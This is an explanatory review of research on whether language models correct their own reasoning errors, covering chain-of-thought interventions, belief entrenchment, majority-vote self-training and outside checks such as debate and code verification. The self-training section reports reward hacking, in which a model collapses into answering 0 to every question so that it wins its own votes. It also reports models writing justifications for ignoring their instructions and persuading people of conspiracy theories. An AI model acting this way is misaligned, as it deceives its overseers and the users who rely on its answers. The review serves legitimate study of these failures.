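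Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through their reasoning. They inserted text such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an irrelevant Wikipedia passage, then had each model continue eight times. On nearly all problems, most continuations still reached the right answer.

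Expressions of doubt seem to help. In reasoning without insertions, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after an insertion. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, the share fell below 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the success rate on logic problems by less than a percentage point. Adding it after a correct step made almost no difference, which is some evidence that the word doesn't lead reasoning models to abandon correct work.

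But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the errors came from outside the model. Errors a model makes itself may be harder to correct. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B at problems from a mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each point. In the attempts it shows, continuations from early points often succeeded, but the success rate then fell sharply and stayed low, with further reasoning mostly building on the mistake.

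Whether further reasoning corrects a mistake also depends on the kind of problem. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

Further reasoning rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one in a study by Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They found 379 points at which a small reasoning model would have answered a maths problem correctly if it had stopped, and had the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer.

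At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that called the earlier work mistaken and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could keep reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why other researchers have reported that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three. If it finishes two of those three, its accuracy on the unfinished problems drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In one larger model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 points over the second half of the allowed length. Accuracy rose by 20 points among the attempts that continued, but the attempts that finished early were mostly right, and losing them lowered the average by 24.4 points.

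### The Martingale Score

In mathematics, a model can often catch a mistake by redoing a calculation, but it has no such check when it considers whether a law will pass or whether a moral view is right. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used questions like these to look for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to revise beliefs in the direction one already leaned, whatever the evidence.

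The test uses a rule from probability theory. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that a law will pass, and expects that another hour of thought will leave her at 70% on average. If she is a Bayesian, she should move to 70% now. She should therefore never be able to predict from her present belief which way she will revise it on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

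For many questions, He and colleagues compared the belief b before a step of reasoning with the change Δb after it, and fitted the line

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + ε

where β₀ is a constant and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if beliefs don't predict revisions. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, and negative if they tend to fall.

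Suppose a model starts four questions with beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and revises them by −3, −1, +1 and +3 percentage points. The revision rises by 2 points for each extra 20 points of initial belief, so the score is 2/20, or 0.1. If the same pattern continued for five steps, the 80% would become 98% and the 20% would become 2%. The evidence of entrenchment is the pattern across many questions, because a single rise from 80% to 83% could reflect a good argument the model thought of.

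He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper, given its reviews. When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Entrenchment would be expected in 18 of the combinations, where the instructions were to argue only for the model's existing belief, but the other 36 scores were all positive.

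| Instructions to the model | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Be critical of your first opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your first opinion | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

*Average Martingale Score of the six models, per step of reasoning.*

Telling a model to be critical of its first opinion made little difference except in forecasting. Debates between two copies of a model worked better in forecasting, since none of their scores differed significantly from zero. But on paper decisions, debates scored higher on average than step-by-step reasoning.

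Combinations with scores further from zero also made worse forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a score near zero corresponded to a Brier penalty slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always forecasting 50%, so the models were poor forecasters even at their best. A score of 0.04 corresponded to a penalty above 0.25. The link is a correlation, and whatever makes a model reason badly could cause both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts. He et al. say they did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

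### Whose beliefs does the score measure?

To measure beliefs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and give its own estimate of the right answer, before the first step and after each later one. The score for DeepSeek R1 therefore describes how R1's reasoning changed GPT-4o's estimates. If GPT-4o is more easily persuaded by arguments it already agrees with, as the students who read about the death penalty were, the score will be positive even if the reasoning is balanced.

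Two people who rated about 20 problems each gave estimates similar to GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. That makes the individual estimates more credible, but people can have the same weakness for agreeable arguments. Using GPT-4o's beliefs may also explain the odd −0.002 in the table, because a model that argues only for its own first opinion will push GPT-4o away from GPT-4o's first opinion whenever the two disagree.

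Even with perfect measurements, a positive score wouldn't always mean bad reasoning. A Bayesian expects her revisions to average zero according to her own probabilities, which may be badly calibrated, as Dawid's forecaster showed. Suppose a model is too cautious at first and gives 60% to claims that are true 90% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 10% of the time. Good reasoning should raise the first probability and lower the second, which would improve the forecasts but also make the score positive.

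Random measurement errors instead push the score down, so they could hide some entrenchment. For example, if a belief that stays at 50% is measured as 60% before a step and 50% after it, it seems to have fallen towards the middle. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) therefore sensibly also uses a second measure, which compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty shrinks.

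The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason. DeepSeek R1, the only clear example of such a model among the six, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. A newer benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), found a similar effect in one model. It tested whether models revise a conclusion when they learn of an exception to a general rule. Significant confirmation bias appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but switching on extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

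### Motivated reasoning in language models

Motivated reasoning in people starts with a wish, but researchers who study language models often use the term more loosely, for reasoning that supports an answer the model had already settled on for some other reason. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called the reasoning motivated if a model changed its answer to the hinted one.

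One kind of hint was an expert's opinion, and another was a label in the question marking one option as correct. For the third, the researchers inserted an answer into the model's own previous turn and then asked it to explain its reasoning. This third kind changed the models' answers most often. Similarly, people in choice-blindness experiments argue for answers that researchers have secretly swapped. But asking a model to explain an answer also implies that the answer is right, so the models may have been deferring to the user rather than defending the answer as their own.

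The models resisted hints most on algebra problems and least on common-sense questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a hint can more easily change an answer when the question is open-ended. This fits with the Martingale Scores, which are higher for contested opinions than for forecasts.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll found that preferences a model acquires in training can lead it to write plausible justifications for ignoring its instructions.

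Language models don't simply copy human motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Pate, He and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion. In one of the original studies, people moved closer to their party's position on an energy law if they expected to have to justify their party loyalty. Across the four studies, no model's answers closely followed the human pattern. Only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons had enough usable answers, because the models often gave no opinion.

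This result is less surprising given that the researchers hadn't assigned the models a party to be loyal to. Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models playing assigned characters showed human-like motivated reasoning. But Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic profiles in one of the four studies and still reached the same conclusion.

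## What happens when a model is trained on its own approval?

Training changes a language model itself, while further reasoning can change only its answer to one question. Many questions have no answer key, so developers can't just reward correct answers. In majority-vote training, they have the model answer each question many times and reward the most common answer.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem 32 times, and its answer is 12 in 19 attempts, 15 in 10, and other numbers in 3. Because 12 is the most common answer, each "12" gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, whether or not 12 is correct. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to make the rewarded answers more likely. It does the same for other questions, taking a new vote each time.

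This can work because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. If the model makes a different mistake on each attempt, the right answer may be the only one that keeps coming up. But if it usually makes the same mistake, the wrong answer will win the vote.

### The feedback on one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the votes do to a single question. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for changing the model too much. If training on one vote continued until it reached the best balance between the two, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/c), where c is the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.72. A majority answer that had probability p would then have probability

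p′ = e × p / (e × p + 1 − p)

Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have reached 97% just as fast, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. With only two possible answers, certainty in either one is an attracting fixed point, and the model converges to whichever answer starts above 50%. The slope at each fixed point is 1/e, or about 0.37, so each update removes about 63% of any small remaining doubt.

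He and colleagues state a theorem that such training converges on the initial majority answer. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already published a similar proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. The first assumption can fail early on by chance, because an answer that the model gives 60% of the time will lose a 32-sample vote to a single rival about 9% of the time. The second assumption does not guarantee convergence, because a probability that always rises could still level off at 70%. The rises must also not shrink too quickly. Real training takes only a small step after each vote, so it moves more slowly than the table suggests.

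He et al. found roughly the expected result when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. On two others the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

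Some models trained on their own approval have ended up doing far worse than they would have by always giving the answer they gave most often before training. Always giving that majority answer would limit the harm, because a model whose majority answer was right on half of all questions would end up getting half of them right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,398 competition maths problems, rewarding it for answers that matched the most common answer among its own attempts. Its accuracy on other problems at first rose about as fast as when they used the correct answers instead. Accuracy had roughly doubled after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply. The reward jumped at about the same time because the model's attempts now agreed with each other: it was writing nearly random text followed by the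 same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on science questions. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 its final answer to every question was 0. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It earned the full reward both times because the reward was based on a vote among its own attempts, and all the others also ended in 0. The vote counted only final answers, so the reward didn't depend on whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

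Always giving the same answer is the surest way to win these votes. Suppose a model answers each problem correctly in 80% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. It will earn an average reward of 0.8, while a model that always answers 0 will earn 1. If an answer key were used for grading, the second model would earn almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem. Such a model never receives feedback that counts against its behavior, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

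The theorem about initial majorities doesn't predict this collapse, because it assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. Zero can't have been the initial majority answer to most of the questions, so the majority must have changed on many of them. The collapse could plausibly start with hard questions. If a model gives 25 different answers in 32 attempts, 0 could win with only four votes. The reward would then make 0 a little more likely on other hard questions too, where it could win more votes. Nobody has shown that collapse begins this way, but it would explain why Shafayat and colleagues could delay it considerably by training only on the easiest third of the problems.

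A model's agreement with itself can also grow faster than its accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 30 competition problems and tested it on the same ones. Training on votes among its own answers raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 22%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 63%. The 63% is a ceiling, since that model had been given the answers to its own test. The model trained on votes came to agree with itself much faster than the one trained on correct answers, and its accuracy levelled off once its agreement was near the maximum.

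Training on fewer questions makes collapse less likely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. With few questions, the model soon gives the same answer to each one every time. All its attempts at a question then earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of questions, the model's attempts at some of them always still disagree, and it can remove that disagreement by giving a single answer to every question.

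He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, and the model was becoming more certain of its wrong answers. Yet it got better at other maths problems.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

That result makes no sense if training on a question changes only the answers to that question. The same is true of an earlier experiment, in which training on majority votes raised the share of 500 maths problems with a correct majority answer from 66% to 85%. If every question had settled on its initial majority answer, that share would have stayed at 66%.

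In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute both results to the fact that all questions change the same parameters. In their main experiment, a model answered 256 questions 16 times each at every step. Each question contributes a small proposed update to all the parameters, and the training program adds these updates together. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from that question's own update, and the rest came from the other questions' updates.

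At the first step, the majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions. On another 76 questions, the model sometimes found the right answer, but a wrong answer was more common. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76 questions. The calculation in which a wrong answer rose from 60% to 97% is a poor guide to training on large batches because it leaves out the other questions.

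To measure the harm done by wrong votes, Wilson and colleagues compared each update with the one that correct answers would have produced from the same attempts. They split the voting update into two parts:

voting update = (1 − s) × true update + sideways part

Here s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that voting leaves out. The sideways part, called misdirection, is at right angles to the true update. If correct answers at step 20 would have moved the model 100 metres north, the votes moved it 98 metres north and 24 metres to one side, or 14 degrees off course. Moderate shrinkage only slows training, but misdirection moves the model in a direction that correct answers would not.

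The effect of wrong votes depends on how much their errors push the model in the same direction. If 100 wrong votes each push it one metre, they will typically move it about 10 metres in total if their directions are unrelated, but 100 metres if they all push the same way. Correct votes partly share a direction because many problems call for the same skills, so in a large batch their combined push outgrows that of unrelated errors.

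Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and w the share with a wrong majority answer. If the errors are about as large as the true pushes, the length R of the sideways part, relative to the true update, is given by

R² = w × (1 + (wB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρₜ)

where ρₑ measures how far the errors from different questions point the same way, and ρₜ does the same for the true pushes. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

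| Questions in a batch | 30% wrong, errors unrelated | 10% wrong, errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

*Values of R from the formula, with ρₜ = 0.02, and ρₑ = 0 for unrelated errors and 0.1 for shared ones.*

Larger batches average out unrelated errors, however common they are, but they can't reduce shared errors, which affect many judgments through a common cause, below a certain level. In this example, a model with a third as many wrong votes ends up further from the intended result because its errors are shared.

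In the main experiment, the errors from different questions were about as unrelated to each other before training as the effects of random rewards, while the true updates were 30 to 60 times more aligned. In all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined, the average voting update had the same direction as the true update, within the margin of error.

They then corrupted the correct rewards in two ways. In one version, they reversed the rewards of randomly chosen attempts. In the other, they reversed the same number of rewards but chose them by length, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones.

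| Rewards reversed | Agreement when reversed at random | Agreement when reversed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

*Agreement with the direction of the true update, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. The estimates are corrected for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.*

Random reversals do so little damage because right answers still earn more on average. If 30% of rewards are reversed, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so training is slower, but it still favours right answers. The rule favours short answers on every question, so its errors all teach the same habit. At 30%, they more than cancelled the true update, and the model would have moved slightly away from the right answers. (The estimate for random reversals at 30%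 is too noisy for a margin of error.)

### When errors stop cancelling

Wilson and colleagues caution that good updates at each step don't guarantee a good final result. They trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They did not analyse why the answers of the model trained on votes became sharply more varied after step 15. Their main comparison also leaves out questions that the model never got right. On those questions, voting can only reward wrong answers. Including all the questions increased the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true update, though the average direction hardly changed.

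By step 20, voting had raised the accuracy of a single attempt on 500 test problems by 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on correct answers. But it had raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts by only 3 points, compared with 10 from correct answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, as He and colleagues would expect, and corrected few of its settled mistakes. Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting, because an attempt without a readable final answer gets no reward under either method. In the run with correct answers, the share of readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

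A few settled mistakes did disappear during training. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. By step 20, voting had corrected 13 of those 66 (20%), whereas resampling the same model would change about 7%. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other questions.

The findings that errors cancel and that models collapse are compatible because they come from different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel at the start in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same model that later collapsed when He and colleagues trained it on votes. Wilson and colleagues' own model gives a hint of what may happen in between. Over nine steps, its errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but more slowly than the true updates. At those rates the errors would never overtake the true updates,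 so a collapse would require either that the errors come to have more in common or that the model run out of useful things to learn.

Answering 0 to everything is an extreme shared error, since every vote for 0 strengthens the same habit. The collapses therefore fit the account given by Wilson and colleagues, who did not observe a collapse themselves. A proper test would track the errors from the first step until accuracy falls, to see whether they converge before the fall.

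Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. By step 846, the model that answered 0 had seen each of its 1,024 questions about 53 times, if it used the standard batch of 64. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also collapsed within 600 steps on a set of 16,384 problems, after seeing each one little more than once. It didn't collapse on the set of 32, though it saw those problems hundreds of times.

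It may matter more that the labels change during training. In ordinary majority-vote training, the model votes again at every step, so it can change which answer counts as right. Rahman and colleagues also tested wrong labels that stayed fixed, replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models coped well when 30% of the labels were wrong, and Qwen models kept improving on maths and science at 70%. Shafayat and colleagues similarly found that training was much more stable when they took all the votes before it began. With fixed labels, a model can't make 0 count as the right answer by voting for it.

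The model can't corrupt fixed votes, but they give a weaker training signal. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's attempts with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These labels were almost as accurate as new votes but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for new votes. Developers therefore have to choose between this weaker signal and a stronger one that the model can corrupt. They could avoid the choice where a calculator or program can check the answers.

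Fixing the votes also wouldn't help with an error that the model already makes across many questions. If a model commits the gambler's fallacy, its wrong answers about dice, coins and roulette all follow from one mistaken rule. Every vote for one of those answers would strengthen the rule, and a larger batch would only add more such votes. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst on widely held misconceptions like this one, but they tested it only on maths problems.

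## Which outside checks break the error, and when do they fail?

Suppose an accountant makes 100 errors in a year, and a colleague who reviews the books catches 75% of them, whatever their cause, leaving 25. Now suppose 60 of the errors come from one misreading of the tax rules, and the colleague learned the same misreading from the same textbook. She will approve all 60. If she catches 75% of the other 40, the books will still contain 70 errors.

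Adding reviewers with the same training helps very little. If every reviewer holds the misconception behind a share s of the errors, and each independently catches any other error with probability c, then the share of errors left after k reviewers is

s + (1 − s)(1 − c)^k

| Reviewers | Errors left if none are shared | Errors left if 60 are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 62.5 |
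| 3 | 1.6 | 60.6 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 60 |

A tax inspector who never read the textbook might catch only 20% of all errors. She would still find about 12 of the remaining 60, while another hundred colleagues would find none.

The firm could also easily overrate the colleague. If it tests her by planting random slips in the books, she will catch 75% of them, but she catches only 30% of the accountant's real errors.

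### Feedback and counterarguments

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. They also agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition, which other people can check without asking how sure the expert feels. The situation must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about the diseases they miss.

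Scored feedback can quickly make people's confidence more accurate. In a 1980 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and say how likely each answer was to be right. After each session, the participants learned how their confidence compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so someone who learns to judge her confidence on one kind of question may still be overconfident on another.

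When no score is available, people can imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students read mixed evidence about the death penalty. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no noticeable difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed both the biased ratings and the reported polarisation.

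The first instruction probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair. The second gave them a specific comparison to make, but they still had to use their own judgment to make it, so it can't expose a mistake that affects both sides. For example, someone who doesn't know that a study needs a control group will overlook a missing one whatever the result.

Asking people to imagine alternative outcomes can backfire if they are asked for too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people asked for ten ways an event could have turned out differently were more inclined to think the actual outcome had been inevitable than people asked for two. People find it hard to think of ten, and seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were unlikely.

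### Arguing in groups

Counterarguments can also come from other people. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

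Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% after the discussion. In all 11 groups where at least one member had started with the right answer, the whole group adopted it. In five of these groups, a single student persuaded others who had all agreed on the wrong answer. The researchers left out one group that rejected a member's correct answer because its members thought a person, such as a widower, might be neither married nor unmarried.

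In four of the 11 groups, someone with the wrong answer was more confident than anyone with the right one, but still gave way. In another experiment, 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer read one short argument for the right one, and 39% changed their minds. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that the same argument still sounded good but was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people accepted it.

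Groups were much less successful when nobody started with the right answer, and only three of those 11 groups found it. Discussion mainly spread an insight that one member already had, so it would have done little to help the accountant and the colleague who shared her misreading.

Confidence may matter more on other problems. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which pairs of people solved easy maths problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

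### Choosing an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study or analyse data together, often with a neutral colleague to settle disputes. Kahneman and Klein's paper was one. In another, Kahneman worked with Matthew Killingsworth on whether money makes people happier. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found in 2010 that everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, but Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it kept rising.

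Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 working Americans, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off at about $100,000 among the least happy fifth. Kahneman's 2010 study, which had found a plateau, used survey questions that most people answered positively at any income, so it could detect a decline in unhappiness but little further improvement among happy people. Someone who reanalysed only the 2010 data would have kept finding the same plateau.

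This approach works because each researcher is motivated to look for mistakes that the other would overlook. But they may still share an assumption. For example, if the people in the survey misreported their happiness in the same way, neither researcher would have had a reason to object.

### Talking to an AI about conspiracy theories

Language models can also act as the opponent. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none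 false.

Evidence seems to account for most of the effect. *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up, found that the effect largely disappeared when researchers told the model to argue without facts. Another study that year found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This fits Nyhan's view that false beliefs often last because people never see a good correction. A believer can usually explain away one objection, but the model could respond to each explanation with more facts.

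A model can also persuade people of a falsehood. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

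If a conversation changes someone's mind, that is weak evidence that she was wrong before. The conversations in the 2024 study were a good check because the model's claims were accurate. The researchers established this by having someone else examine the claims.

### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Starting a new conversation is the easiest way for a language model to get a second opinion, and it helped the models that overrated code they had just written. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun tested it on other kinds of errors. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. One function, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

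| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

*F1 combines the first two columns and is high only if both are. The second row leaves out one run.*

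A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

The first version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song later found that, in one run of that condition, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. He couldn't confirm that they were the model's real output, so he excluded the run. Including it would make the advantage statistically significant (p = 0.043). Language also complicates the comparison, because the work was in Korean and the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English.

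Song's study may understate how much a fresh session helps with a model's real errors, because Song planted the errors, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient mainly towards code they had really written. But a fresh session uses the same model, so it can't remove a misconception that the model has in every conversation.

The paper's own history illustrates this limit. Song had one fresh session review the draft, and it found 15 errors. Another session then found that seven of the draft's 15 references had wrong or invented author names. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that aren't in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake when he checked every citation against its source.

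### Other models and debate

A judge from another company doesn't share the writer's exact training, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

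Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. These studies cover models released by early 2025, so the errors of late 2026 models may be more or less similar. The findings suggest that a panel of the best models may be less independent than one would expect from models made by different companies. Before relying on a panel, a developer should measure how often its members miss the same errors in work with known answers.

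Debate uses other models as opponents instead of judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. The judges' task was easier because one debater always defended the right answer and a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the story.

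Without such help, debate may add little. Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li reported in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that most of the improvement from a common form of debate came from having the models vote. In their mathematical model, the debaters' average belief in the right answer is a martingale, so another round of debate is not expected to raise it.

Models may also defer to each other for bad reasons. *Cross-Context Review* mentions another 2025 paper by the same three researchers, who removed the labels distinguishing each model's own answers from those of other models. For one model, the gap between its tendency to adopt other models' answers and its tendency to keep its own fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Removing the labels removes a bias towards particular speakers, but the debating models can still share a mistake.

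### Running a program

Majority-vote training rewards a model for giving its most common answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) improves this training by checking answers with code, whose output doesn't depend on which answer is popular. A second model, the verifier, turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. In the best setting for one of the models, a solution whose answer matches gets five votes instead of one.

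Suppose 30 of 64 attempts give the wrong answer 12, 14 give the right answer 15, and the rest give various other answers. An ordinary vote picks 12. Now suppose two of the 30 wrong solutions and eight of the 14 right ones pass the check, and each solution that passes counts as five votes. Then 12 gets 38 votes and 15 gets 46, so training rewards the right answer.

On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a small model solved 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training on ordinary votes and 20.8% after training on votes with the check. AIME has only 30 problems, so the check added about one and a half correct answers. But training with the check did better in all 15 combinations of model and test. About half of the gain on AIME remained when the verifier only read the solutions and ran no code.

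The verifier could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems by itself, but it didn't need to be good at maths, since writing a program to check a solution can be much easier than finding one. When the small model acted as its own verifier, its score reached only 16.7%. Two larger models, however, did almost as well checking their own solutions as they did with the separate verifier.

Liao and colleagues also tried puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. The answer is that A is a knave and B is a knight. For the check, the verifier translated each solution into logical formulas, and a program tested them. Training on ordinary votes lowered a model's accuracy on such puzzles from 52% to 49%, while training with the check raised it to 79%.

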